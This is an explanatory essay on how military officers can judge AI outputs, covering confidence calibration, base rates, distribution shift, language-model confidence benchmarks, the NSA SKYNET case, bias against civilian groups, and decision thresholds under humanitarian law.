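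Calibration error depends on how the testers group the outputs. It also averages over everything in a group, so a model could be too confident about tractors and not confident enough about tanks, and the two errors would cancel out. Small groups give unreliable results. With 100 outputs and a true rate of 85%, chance alone can easily move the observed share by seven points either way. A low calibration error also doesn't make a model useful. If 2% of the vehicles in an area are tanks, a model that gives every vehicle a 2% chance of being a tank is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone find one.

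Testers also use the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability for one output and y is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer it in *ConfidenceBench* because it doesn't require sorting outputs into groups, but it mixes calibration with accuracy. A ranking measure called AUROC gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence scores are no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

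### Correcting the scores

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) pointed out that newer networks could become more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time. It also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. Developers divide all the raw scores by one constant, T, before turning them into confidences. They choose T so that the confidences fit a set of examples kept out of training.

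If the raw scores are 3 for "tank" and 0 for "tractor", the standard formula gives 95% confidence in "tank". With T = 2, the scores become 1.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 82%. The label stays the same because "tank" still has the higher score. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, so a model that mistakes tractors for tanks will still do so, but with a more realistic confidence score.

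The correction may not work for inputs unlike the examples used to choose T. If those examples were pictures taken on clear summer days, T reflects how overconfident the model is in those conditions. When it snows, outputs marked 82% might be right only half the time, and the software will still divide by 2. To choose a better value, somebody would need pictures taken in snow, along with the right answers.

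### How rare the target is

An alert can become much less reliable even if the detector works exactly as it did in the tests. Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 vehicles in a valley, and 20 of them are rocket launchers. The detector finds 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of other vehicles. It will flag 18 of the 20 launchers and 49 of the other 980 vehicles, so 18 of its 67 alerts, or 27%, will be right.

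This result surprises many people, because they take the 90% to be the chance that an alert is right. In fact it is the share of launchers that the detector finds. The general formula is

share of alerts that are right = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the proportion of vehicles that are launchers, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. Now suppose the developers tested the detector on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles. It would have flagged 450 launchers and 25 others, so 95% of the alerts would have been right. The detector is the same in both cases, but launchers are much rarer in the valley. A confidence score that matched the developers' test would be far too high there.

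If the enemy puts out decoys and the false alarm rate doubles to 10%, there will be 98 false alerts, and only about 16% of all alerts will be right. At the original 5% rate, a second sensor with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first sensor's. Counting only the vehicles that both sensors flag leaves about 16 launchers and two or three false alarms, so roughly 87% of the joint alerts are right, but the pair misses about four launchers instead of two. If the same decoys fool both sensors, most of the gain disappears.

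The absence of an alert is also informative, because only two of the 933 vehicles that the first detector doesn't flag are launchers. That figure covers only vehicles the camera recorded, so it excludes those parked in barns.

To work out such figures, an operator needs error rates from comparable conditions and an estimate of how many launchers are in the area. That estimate can only come from intelligence, which may be poor. If 100 of the 1,000 vehicles were launchers, an alert would be right two times in three, but if only five were, it would be right about one time in twelve. Even a rough range shows whether an alert is probably right or wrong. A 27% chance that an alert is right may well justify sending another drone, but hardly a strike.

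### When the pictures change

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the test that Holland Michel cites. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that an experimental target recognition program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor viewing the scene at a slant, then several missiles in data from another sensor almost directly overhead. On the second task, the program was right about 25% of the time, though its own confidence was 90%. Its expected calibration error must therefore have been at least 0.65.

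Simpson said the system failed because it was trained on the wrong data. The published account doesn't give the number of images, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, readers can't tell which change mattered. But it shows why a commander can't rely on the score to reveal that conditions have changed. The article also explains why armed forces have difficulty getting more data, the obvious remedy. Developers of driverless cars can easily film more pedestrians, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles from unusual angles are hard to get, so researchers increasingly generate artificial ones.

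*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found the same problem in newer, general-purpose models for satellite images. Temperature scaling worked on images like those used to choose T, but made no difference under simulated heavy cloud, where one model's calibration error was 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. Averaging several models helped somewhat. Replacing a model's final stage with one designed to estimate uncertainty roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but no method solved the problem completely.

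*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence scores in fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. In another experiment, a detector trained on one set of street scenes and tested on a different set erred mostly by missing objects. Such errors are hard for an operator to notice because the screen shows no box or confidence score for a missed vehicle.

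Some systems use a method called conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a score and guarantees that the set will contain the truth, say, 90% of the time. Like a confidence score, the guarantee depends on the examples used to set it up being representative. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) deals with software that works out a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. The computer-generated examples were not representative of real photographs, so the researchers altered them to look more like real ones. This may bring the actual rate closer to the promised one, but the rate is no longer guaranteed.

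*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), however, found that newer image models tend to be underconfident on familiar pictures and that their calibration holds up much better than that of older models when conditions change. This is good news, though part of it may be luck. If a model starts out underconfident and its accuracy then falls, its confidence scores will match its accuracy at some point. If conditions got bad enough, the model would become overconfident, so an operator would still have to know how far conditions had changed.

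*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, software generally cannot work out its own accuracy in a new place from the pictures and scores alone, because the same pictures and scores are compatible with different levels of accuracy. Methods that attempt this assume that the relation between confidence and error has stayed the same, which is hard to ensure with radar.

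Somebody has to check a sample of outputs against the truth. Checking about a hundred gives the share that are right to within roughly ten percentage points. A peacetime unit could do this on an exercise in a few days. In war it may mean sending people to look at the vehicles, and the season or the enemy's camouflage may change before they have checked a hundred. It still seems worth doing, because even twenty checks would have exposed a model that was right a quarter of the time but had scores around 90%.

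### How well current models state their confidence

Armed forces are also interested in general-purpose models that read reports, interpret images and answer questions in ordinary language. A user can ask such a model how sure it is. The number it gives is generated text, like the rest of its answer, and may have little to do with the probabilities inside the model.

In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that hardly anyone could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model that guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute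 per question. One of these two was also the most accurate model, so accuracy and good calibration can go together, but several reasonably accurate models had poor Brier scores.

On tasks closer to staff work, some models' stated confidence matches their accuracy much better than others'. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions, three times each, using folders of invented financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% on almost everything and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave confidence ratings much closer to its accuracy. When its folder held only the relevant documents, the answers it rated at 90% or more had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% were right. With irrelevant documents added, the average confidence of such answers was 93.5%, and 88.9% were right.

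Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers as wrong, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. In the larger folders, 72% of the wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or more by the original grading, and about 50% did after a provisional regrading. Either way, high confidence did not rule out an error. The six models also tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.43 by the original grading and 0.21 after regrading. Asking a second company's model is therefore a useful check, but a weaker one than it appears.

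Scores can be badly wrong as probabilities and still be useful for sorting. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, and then try to solve them. It solved nine of the 87 valid problems, or 10%, but its average forecast had been 62%, for a calibration error of 0.513. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems with forecasts of 75% or more (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). An intelligence unit might use scores like these to decide which of 500 images an analyst should look at first, but it could not use them as the chance that any one image shows a launcher.

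Part of the problem seems to be how models put their confidence into words. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal numbers of the language models it studied contain well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that this information is almost unrelated to the confidence the models state. When the researchers adjusted the internal numbers to align the two, calibration improved considerably. A developer with access to the model could make this adjustment, but an officer at a screen can't.

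Asking a model to show its reasoning does not reliably make its stated confidence more trustworthy. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied what an image model had written about a picture before the model stated its confidence. In roughly two thirds of cases, the model's stated confidence in what it saw hardly changed. That share was slightly higher after training meant to improve calibration. When a model gives a careful-looking description followed by "9 out of 10", the number may therefore depend very little on the description.

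### When the picture cannot support an answer

A model should sometimes give no answer. If it was trained only on cars and tanks, it will label a combine harvester as one or the other. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a basic limitation that a model answers even when the input is unlike anything in its training. Out-of-distribution detection aims to flag such inputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains the usual test, in which researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar images and use AUROC to measure how well an uncertainty score separates them. A good result shows that the method recognises the kinds of unfamiliar image the researchers thought to include. It is weaker evidence that the method would flag a vehicle under a new type of camouflage net, which may look familiar to the model.

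Models that combine images and language may also give the expected answer instead of the one the picture supports. In one of Vankadaru and DuTell's examples, a model may call an eagle on a pirate's shoulder a parrot. They tested models on hundreds of such pictures and found that blurring made the expected answer more likely. In seven of the tests, the strongest blur reduced the share of answers that followed the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the expectation was weak or strong. Sharpening the unexpected object did not help.

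Three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, were given part of the experiment and also relied less on degraded pictures. Blur and strength of expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation between cases in the open models, so an operator can't use them to predict a particular error. Still, a model shown a blurred picture of a military convoy may well report a civilian lorry as another army truck, because military convoys usually contain army trucks.

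*VL-Calibration* (2026) sorted the confident mistakes of vision-language models and found that most involved describing things that were not in the picture or getting their features wrong, rather than reasoning badly from a correct description. This suggests that an officer should compare the model's description with the image before assessing its argument.

Whether models admit that they can't see enough depends heavily on their instructions. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested 16 models on pairs of simulated videos of moving objects. One video in each pair showed the outcome, while in the other a wall blocked the view or the video stopped too early. The test also included questions that made no sense whatever the video showed. The models noticed these impossible questions about four times as readily as they noticed missing visual evidence. Overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined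 to answer only 30% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-5 Pro only 18%.

When the instructions allowed "I don't know" as an answer, these figures rose to 83% and 64%. The two models also refused more questions that they could have answered, but only 4.2% and 1.7% of them. Pramono and colleagues could often tell from the internal numbers of one of the open models whether a question was answerable, even when the model had answered it. Newer models may do better, but a unit can easily repeat the test by covering half the lens, asking what is behind the wall, and checking whether the system makes up an answer.

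## Finding the assumptions and biases built into an output

Even with a clear picture and a well-calibrated score, the officer would have to work out which features led the system to label the vehicle "enemy". Either someone chose measurable features to stand for hostility, or a training procedure picked them out of earlier examples.

### From phone calls to a lawful target

Suppose software marks a man as a member of an armed group because his phone exchanged 40 calls with a known commander's phone last month. The call count is a measurement. The phone company's records may contain errors, but two analysts who count the calls in them should get the same number.

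The software's conclusion that the two men are associated already depends on two assumptions, that each man is the only user of his phone and that people who call each other this often have a connection that matters to the war. Both could be false in a village where families share handsets and the commander's brother-in-law runs the only garage. An analyst can check them, for example by asking somebody who knows the village or comparing the voices on several calls.

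Inferring membership from association requires a much bolder assumption. A commander also calls relatives, a doctor, a landlord and perhaps a reporter, and a rule that frequent calls mean membership would treat them all like a courier. What the man does, such as carrying messages or taking orders, would be better evidence of membership.

Phone records cannot settle whether he is a lawful target, because that is a legal question. Members of armed groups have no combatant status in law and often wear no uniform, so the answer depends on a person's behaviour and function. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, belonging to an armed group makes someone targetable only if his continuous function is to fight, while the United States takes a broader view. Two lawyers could therefore agree on every fact about the man and still disagree about whether an attack on him would be legal. Even if he is a fighter,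 he may have surrendered. The ICRC writes that "technical indicators can never substitute human, legally mandated judgements".

Each assumption also makes the conclusion less certain. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the man alone uses the phone. If he does, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the calls concern the group's business, and if they do, a 50% chance that he is a member. The chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%. He could still be a member for reasons unrelated to the calls, but the software has no evidence of that, and the screen shows only the word "member".

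People make such mistakes without software too. Holland Michel mentions a December 2008 airstrike in Gaza that decision makers approved because they mistook oxygen tanks that civilians were carrying for rockets. But a colleague can ask a human analyst why she thinks an object is a rocket, while a software user may first have to discover that there was an assumption. It often helps to ask who else would leave the same traces. If doctors and journalists would, the label needs other evidence.

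### Written rules and learned parameters

Around 2012, the US National Security Agency (NSA) searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers in a programme called SKYNET. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show both written criteria and a machine-learning model. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist Al Qaeda Member* (2015) quotes some of the criteria from one NSA presentation, including recent trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, "excessive SIM or handset swapping", "incoming calls only" and visits to airports.

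An analyst who knows Pakistan could object to each item on this list. Traders travel between Peshawar and Lahore, people swap SIM cards to get cheaper rates, and someone who has run out of credit can only receive calls. The criteria may still be useful in combination, and at least everyone can see what they are.

The learned model appears in another presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET*, from June 2012. It is a random forest, made up of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone, such as whether it connected to more than 30 masts in a week. Training picks the questions and cut-offs that best separate known couriers' phones from other phones. Each tree then labels the phone, and the share of trees that label it "courier" can serve as its score.

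An engineer can print out a single decision tree and follow it. But Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports 80 variables for each phone user, and a forest may contain hundreds of trees. The same fact may count towards "courier" in one tree and against it in another, so nobody can get a list of reasons by reading the trees. A neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognition, has no separate questions to print out, only numbers called parameters.

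Holland Michel writes that each of these parameters represents an assumption about what the observed characteristics mean. This seems too broad a use of "assumption", because a single parameter usually has no meaning that anyone could state, and changing it may make no difference to the output. The assumptions lie in how the parameters work together, which makes them harder to find than if they were written out in a list of a million items.

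Testers can find some assumptions and biases by changing one input at a time. They can take the airport visits out of a phone's record, or edit the rifle out of a photograph, and see whether the score drops. This works well for assumptions that somebody already suspects. Combinations of inputs are harder to test. With 80 variables, testing all 3,160 pairs is feasible, but even if each variable had only two possible values, there would be about 10^24 combinations in all.

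Assumptions are often easier to find in the training examples. Holland Michel cites an Amazon tool for vetting job applicants. Its developers trained it on past hiring decisions, in which men had been more successful, and it marked down CVs that contained words related to women. Anyone who looked at the hiring records could have guessed that the tool might learn to do this, even though nobody had written it as a rule. For a military classifier, this means asking who labelled the examples and what they counted as "hostile".

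### What is known about SKYNET

The NSA's analysts used SKYNET to look for the couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leaders among about 55 million phones. They assumed that people who travel and use their phones the way couriers do are likely to be couriers. Their reasoning differs from that in the example of the commander because they did not trace calls from known phones.

They had seven courier phones to learn from. To test the model, they left out one phone at a time, trained it on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked whether it could find the one left out. When they set the threshold to catch half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of the other phones. They then gathered more examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", keeping only phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This reduced the false alarm rate to 0.008%.

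The analysts treated the random phones as innocent, which probably did little harm to the test, since very few could have belonged to couriers. The small number of known couriers is a bigger problem. If half of seven couriers score above a threshold, the share among all couriers could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The extra examples also introduced some circularity. By keeping phones with interesting travel patterns, the analysts taught the model that such patterns are a sign of a courier, although this was one of the things they were trying to find out.

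Even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms among 55 million phones. Popular Science worked out that a rate of 0.18% would produce about 99,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.008% would produce 4,400. At the lower rate, if there were 100 couriers in the country and the model flagged 50 of them, only about 1% of its alerts would be correct.

The analysts found that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance, whereas a random choice would have produced fewer than one. The NSA took this as a hopeful sign. It suggests that the model's scores matched the agency's earlier suspicions far more often than chance, but it doesn't show that those suspicions were right. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist".

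Outside experts criticized the NSA's analysis. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* quotes the data scientist Patrick Ball, who called the methods "ridiculously optimistic". SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* reports correspondence with an expert who thought random forests were a good method but found the training data insufficient and unrepresentative. The NSA's own analysts called their results preliminary.

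The case became famous because the highest-scoring phone on the route between Peshawar and Lahore was listed as "PROB" (apparently "probably") belonging to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times. A slide with his photograph labels him a member of al-Qaeda and gives his number on a US terrorism watch list. He denied being a member, and letters from bin Laden's house suggest that al-Qaeda dealt with him as a journalist. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. A reporter with his sources would presumably have much the same travel and call patterns whether or not he belonged to al-Qaeda.

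The slides show only that the model scored phones by how closely their use resembled that of couriers. People often say the software worked out that Zaidan belonged to al-Qaeda, and Holland Michel writes that it gave him a higher probability of membership than many actual members. But the label "member" seems to have come from somewhere else. The Intercept found no evidence for it in the slides, and infers from the watch-list number that the government already had a file on him. The NSA declined to answer questions about the label. If the inference is right, people labelled Zaidan before the model scored him. An analyst might then have taken the score as independent confirmation of the label, although Zaidan's work as a journalist could explain both.

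It is unknown whether SKYNET led to anybody's death. Privacy International and others suggested it might have led to thousands of deaths, given how many people US drone strikes had killed in Pakistan, but the slides do not connect the model to any strike. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records such as who called whom and from where. His remark confirms that such records played a part in targeting, but not that SKYNET did.

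Zaidan sued the US government because he believed that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (June 2018), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the link between SKYNET and the kill list "mere speculation" and noted that Zaidan had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. The judge was deciding only whether Zaidan had grounds to sue and did not examine how the NSA used the model, so the ruling doesn't show that the SKYNET list was harmless. As Popular Science points out, outsiders don't know whether the agency later improved the model or abandoned it.

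### How old the label is

Some assumptions are much simpler than those built into SKYNET. If a target database lists a building as a barracks, somebody once established that it was one, and anyone who relies on the entry today assumes it still is.

Suppose 3% of the sites in the database change their use each year. The chance that a site has kept the same use for ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74%, so a ten-year-old label has about a 26% chance of being out of date. The chance of being out of date is about 14% for a five-year-old label and 46% for a twenty-year-old one.

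The 3% rate is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At 1% a year, a ten-year-old label would have about a 10% chance of being wrong, and at 10% a year, about 65%. The rate also varies between buildings. A missile silo will probably remain one, but a rented office may change tenants every other year, and in wartime displaced families move into empty buildings. An average rate for the whole database could therefore greatly overstate the chance of error for silos and greatly understate it for offices.

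The officer needs to know when someone last made an observation that could have revealed a change. The date on the file may be misleading, because an analyst may have corrected a spelling last month and left a label from 2015 in place. A new satellite picture may not help either, since a building's roof looks the same after a clinic moves in. Out-of-date target data reportedly contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

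Learned models also go out of date, because their parameters reflect the world at the time of training. Holland Michel notes that a system that starts with no harmful bias can acquire one as a conflict changes, and that the shift may be too gradual for operators to notice before it does damage. Retraining during use can help, but automatic updates can introduce new biases.

### Where bias comes from

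The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (August 2025) uses "bias" narrowly, to mean an unintended, systematic and unfair tendency for or against certain people. A broader sense that also covers objects and settings is more useful to an officer, because a model that confuses tractors with armoured cars endangers farmers even though its error is about vehicles.

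A common source of bias is training data that don't represent the place where a system is used. A target recognition system tuned to one army's equipment will tend to do worse against another's. SIPRI gives similar examples for people. If the media publish more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a model trained on those pictures may be more likely to label black people as threats. If the pictures include nobody in a wheelchair, the model may fail to detect people who use one. Collecting more of the same data would not help in either case.

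Designers' beliefs can have the same effect, even in software with no learned parts. If they write a rule that anyone carrying a weapon is a potential target, the software will flag hunters and police officers, and perhaps photographers whose equipment looks like a weapon. Designers often rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they want to know. SIPRI mentions phone activity as a proxy for the presence of civilians. A poor district with few phones would then look emptier than it is, and an attack there would seem less dangerous to civilians.

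Proxies for hostility can make civilians look like fighters. Prepaid phone cards may suggest an insurgent in one country, but everybody may use them in another. SIPRI gave a group of experts a hypothetical case in which a weapon would hold its fire if it detected someone with their arms raised above their head. Several of the experts objected that people in some cultures may surrender with other gestures. Planning software also depends on its designers' choices. If they measured success by damage to the enemy, the plan with the highest "probability of success" may also kill many civilians.

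Earlier use of a system can also produce bias. Suppose two districts are equally dangerous, and a patrol in either has a one in ten chance of finding a weapons cache. Last year the army sent 80 patrols to the northern district and found eight caches, and sent 20 to the southern district and found two. Software that counts only the finds will rate the north four times as dangerous. If the commander assigns patrols by that rating, next year's finds will be similar and seem to confirm it. Dividing the finds by the number of patrols would show that the districts are equally dangerous, but only if somebody recorded where the patrols went. Holland Michel notes that software for predicting crime has led to disproportionate policing of low-income areas.

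Bias is harder to notice when the user shares it. An operator who already distrusts the people of a particular district is less likely to question why the software keeps marking them as threats.

### Error rates by group

An overall error rate can hide a severe bias. Suppose 1,000 civilians live in a valley, and 100 of them carry arms lawfully, as hunters, guards or police officers. A threat detector raises a false alarm on 1% of unarmed civilians and on 30% of armed ones, so it wrongly flags nine of the 900 unarmed civilians and 30 of the 100 armed ones. The overall false alarm rate is 3.9%, which matches neither group's rate. Armed civilians are a tenth of the population but account for more than three quarters of the false alarms.

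In the next valley, 400 of 1,000 civilians carry arms. The same detector will wrongly flag six of the 600 unarmed civilians and 120 of the armed ones, so the overall false-alarm rate rises to 12.6%. If its developers had tested it in a town where only ten people in a thousand carry arms, they would have reported a rate of about 1.3%, and an officer in this valley would see almost ten times as many false alarms as that figure suggests.

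With the rates for each group, an officer can estimate the overall rate for any valley. If s is the share of civilians who carry arms, the overall rate is s × 30% + (1 − s) × 1%. The officer needs only a rough idea of s, which a local police chief or interpreter may be able to give. The two rates also need to hold in the new place, which an officer can't assume if people there carry different weapons or carry them differently.

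Error rates for small groups are hard to measure. With only ten armed civilians in a test, the testers might see one false alarm or six by chance. A random sample of the population will contain few people from any small group, so testers have to think of the group and then seek out its members.

The developers could probably reduce false alarms on armed civilians by requiring stronger evidence before the software flags anyone with a weapon. But since most fighters carry weapons, the software would then miss more of them. Even when the error rates are known, somebody has to decide how many missed fighters are acceptable to avoid one false alarm on a hunter. If the developers make that choice without telling anyone, it becomes another assumption that the commander doesn't know about.

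### Sex, age, disability and ethnicity

States often raise bias in debates about military AI. Nine, including Austria, Canada and Mexico, submitted a working paper on it to the Geneva talks in March 2024. But Bruun and Bo (2025) complain in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* that these debates rarely cover how bias leads to harm or how to address it.

According to SIPRI, biased software may wrongly identify civilians as targets or fail to detect them. Young men are the most likely to be misidentified, because training data may associate enemy behaviour with groups of young men carrying weapons, and a hunting party or a wedding with celebratory gunfire can look similar. Women, children and people with disabilities seem more at risk of being overlooked. For example, if designers use the male body as the standard when they model a weapon's effects, the software may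 underestimate the harm to children or pregnant women.

Data can misrepresent people with disabilities in two ways. A model trained on too few examples of their behaviour may classify shouting, or a failure to respond, as hostile. Their share of the population can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during a conflict, according to SIPRI, so software that uses pre-war data will underestimate it. Many disabilities aren't visible to a drone's camera, so the underestimate may matter less for detecting people than for predicting how many will get away after a warning.

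SIPRI's examples involving ethnic and religious minorities mostly concern ordinary customs that a model has not encountered. The model might classify a building as a command post because worshippers gather around it at unusual hours. The risk is greatest where a building's status depends on how people use it, because the model then has to interpret human behaviour.

Most of this is argument. SIPRI's researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a workshop at which 15 people discussed hypothetical cases. They did not test a military system or report error rates for one. The figures on disability describe populations rather than software.

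*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured error rates in three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Unequal error rates can therefore be large, and developers can release a product without noticing or fixing them. These results are weak evidence of the size of the problem in a drone's target recognition, which works with different images and a different task. The examples from SIPRI's workshop are plausible, and an army would be unwise to wait for battlefield proof before testing for them. But any claim about how much more often a military system misidentifies one ethnic group than another should be supported by test results.

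International humanitarian law prohibits "adverse distinction", such as giving some prisoners less food because of their religion, but it is unclear whether this rule covers the choice of targets. SIPRI argues that the duty to take precautions applies in any case, and that an army can breach it through negligence. If commanders could reasonably have foreseen that the software would overlook part of the population, they may be at fault even if nobody intended it.

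### What to ask the developer

The experts SIPRI consulted thought operators should know what data the developers used, how they labelled it, how they trained the system, and how the system performed in tests. Civilian developers have formats for such information. A "datasheet" records where a data set came from and how people collected it, and a "model card" sets out a model's intended uses and its test results, ideally broken down by group.

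General assurances that the data are "diverse" are of little use to an officer. More specific questions would be:

- Where and when did the developers collect the examples, and what did they leave out?
- Who labelled them, and what instructions did they have? If the label is "armed", did a farmer with a shovel count?
- What are the rates of false alarms and of missed detections for each group, and how many cases does each figure rest on?
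- In which seasons, terrain and types of settlement did they test the system?
- When did they last update the model, and did they repeat the tests afterwards?

The developer may not want to disclose what the training data contained, because companies treat their data as trade secrets. Even the supplier may not know, since many military systems build on general-purpose models that another company trained. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but it isn't clear how many governments would insist on this. Outsiders know even less. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found it hard to establish which technologies a reported system contains and, without privileged access, what part it played in a particular attack.

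Some technical experts think that nobody can adequately audit a military system based on machine learning, because its workings are too opaque. Opacity is more of an obstacle to explaining a system's errors than to counting them. To measure how often a system wrongly flags armed civilians, testers need pictures of armed civilians, the correct label for each and permission to run the software, but not access to its parameters. An army could run this test itself before buying the system and write the results into the contract. The test would not show whether operators who learn of a bias correct for it.

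But suitable pictures may not exist. Soldiers rarely surrender on camera, so developers have few examples to train or test on. Information about enemy forces is often secret, and the enemy may have planted some of it. Data about local civilians exist only if somebody collects them, and some of the experts SIPRI consulted warned that this would mean more surveillance. For example, an army might first have to film the valley's hunters to find out how often its software mistakes them for fighters.

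## Judging whether a known flaw matters for this decision

An officer who asks all these questions may end up with a long list of flaws in the label "enemy vehicle". Perhaps the camera performs poorly in haze, the model confuses two types of tank, the position is accurate only to within 50 metres, and the developers tested the software on very few tractors. A flaw matters only if it could change what the officer should do. Every output has flaws, so an officer who refused to act on flawed outputs would never act on any.

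The confusion between tank types probably couldn't change the officer's decision. If the enemy uses both and the same shell destroys either, the officer would do the same thing in both cases. The error in position makes no difference on an empty plain, but it could kill the family in a house 30 metres from the vehicle.

### Testing whether a flaw is relevant

The officer can check this in five steps:

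1. State the decision and the alternatives. "Fire now or wait for a second drone" is more useful than "Is the label reliable?"
2. Name the claims the decision rests on. A strike requires, among other things, that the vehicle is military, that it is where the screen shows it, and that the harm to civilians will not be excessive.
3. Vary each doubtful input across its plausible range.
4. See whether the right decision changes anywhere in that range.
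5. If it doesn't, set the flaw aside for this decision. If it does, consult an independent source, change the plan so that the flaw no longer matters, or do not act.

Suppose a shell is dangerous within 50 metres of where it lands, and the displayed position may be off by up to 50 metres. Anyone within 100 metres of that position is then at risk. If the nearest house is 400 metres away, the officer can ignore the error without finding out how large it is. If the house is 80 metres away, anyone inside is safe if the position is exact but may not be if it is off, so the officer needs a better position or a different plan.

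The hardest part is choosing a range wide enough to reveal the flaws that matter, but not so wide that every flaw seems to matter. Test results and past errors in similar conditions are a better guide than the officer's impression of what is likely. A position error and a strong wind might each be harmless alone but put the house at risk together, so the officer should vary such factors together as well as one at a time.

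### One output, several decisions

The rocket-launcher alert that was right 27% of the time can justify some actions and not others. For decisions that are only about costs and benefits, a simple rule is to act if

p > c / (b + c)

where p is the chance that the alert is right, b the benefit of acting on a correct alert, and c the cost of acting on a false one. If a wasted drone flight costs 1 unit and finding a launcher is worth 30, a closer look is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 1/31, or about 3%. Nobody knew exactly how many launchers were in the valley, and the plausible numbers put the chance anywhere between 8% and 67%. All of that range is above 3%, so the officer can send the drone without a better estimate.

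Now suppose the officer must decide whether to send a supply convoy by a longer road. If an unnecessary detour does 2 units of harm and avoiding a real launcher does 3 units of good, the detour is justified when the chance of a real launcher is above 40%. The number of launchers matters here because that chance could be above or below the threshold. For a strike, the number again doesn't matter, this time because the alert alone would not justify force anywhere in the range. Even at 67%, one alert in three would be false.

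### Why a threshold cannot settle who is a civilian

Under the rule that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian, a commander cannot apply the same formula to a strike on a person, because a target's value does not reduce the doubt about his status. If the benefit of killing an enemy leader were 19 times the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, the threshold would be 5%, and the formula would recommend attacking a man who was 95% likely to be a civilian. Military value enters the legal assessment when the commander weighs the expected harm to bystanders against the advantage of hitting a target whose status is already settled.

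The law doesn't set a percentage for what counts as doubt. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Some lawyers read the rule more strictly, but neither reading makes the required certainty depend on how much the army wants to kill the man.

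A commander deciding how much more checking to do can take into account its military drawbacks, such as delay or extra risk to troops. Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that a check is feasible, and therefore mandatory, if its benefit to civilians outweighs these drawbacks. If two in ten proposed targets are civilians, a check that halves the error rate spares ten civilians per hundred proposed targets. If only one in a hundred is a civilian, the same check spares one per two hundred, and may no longer be required if it is slow or dangerous.

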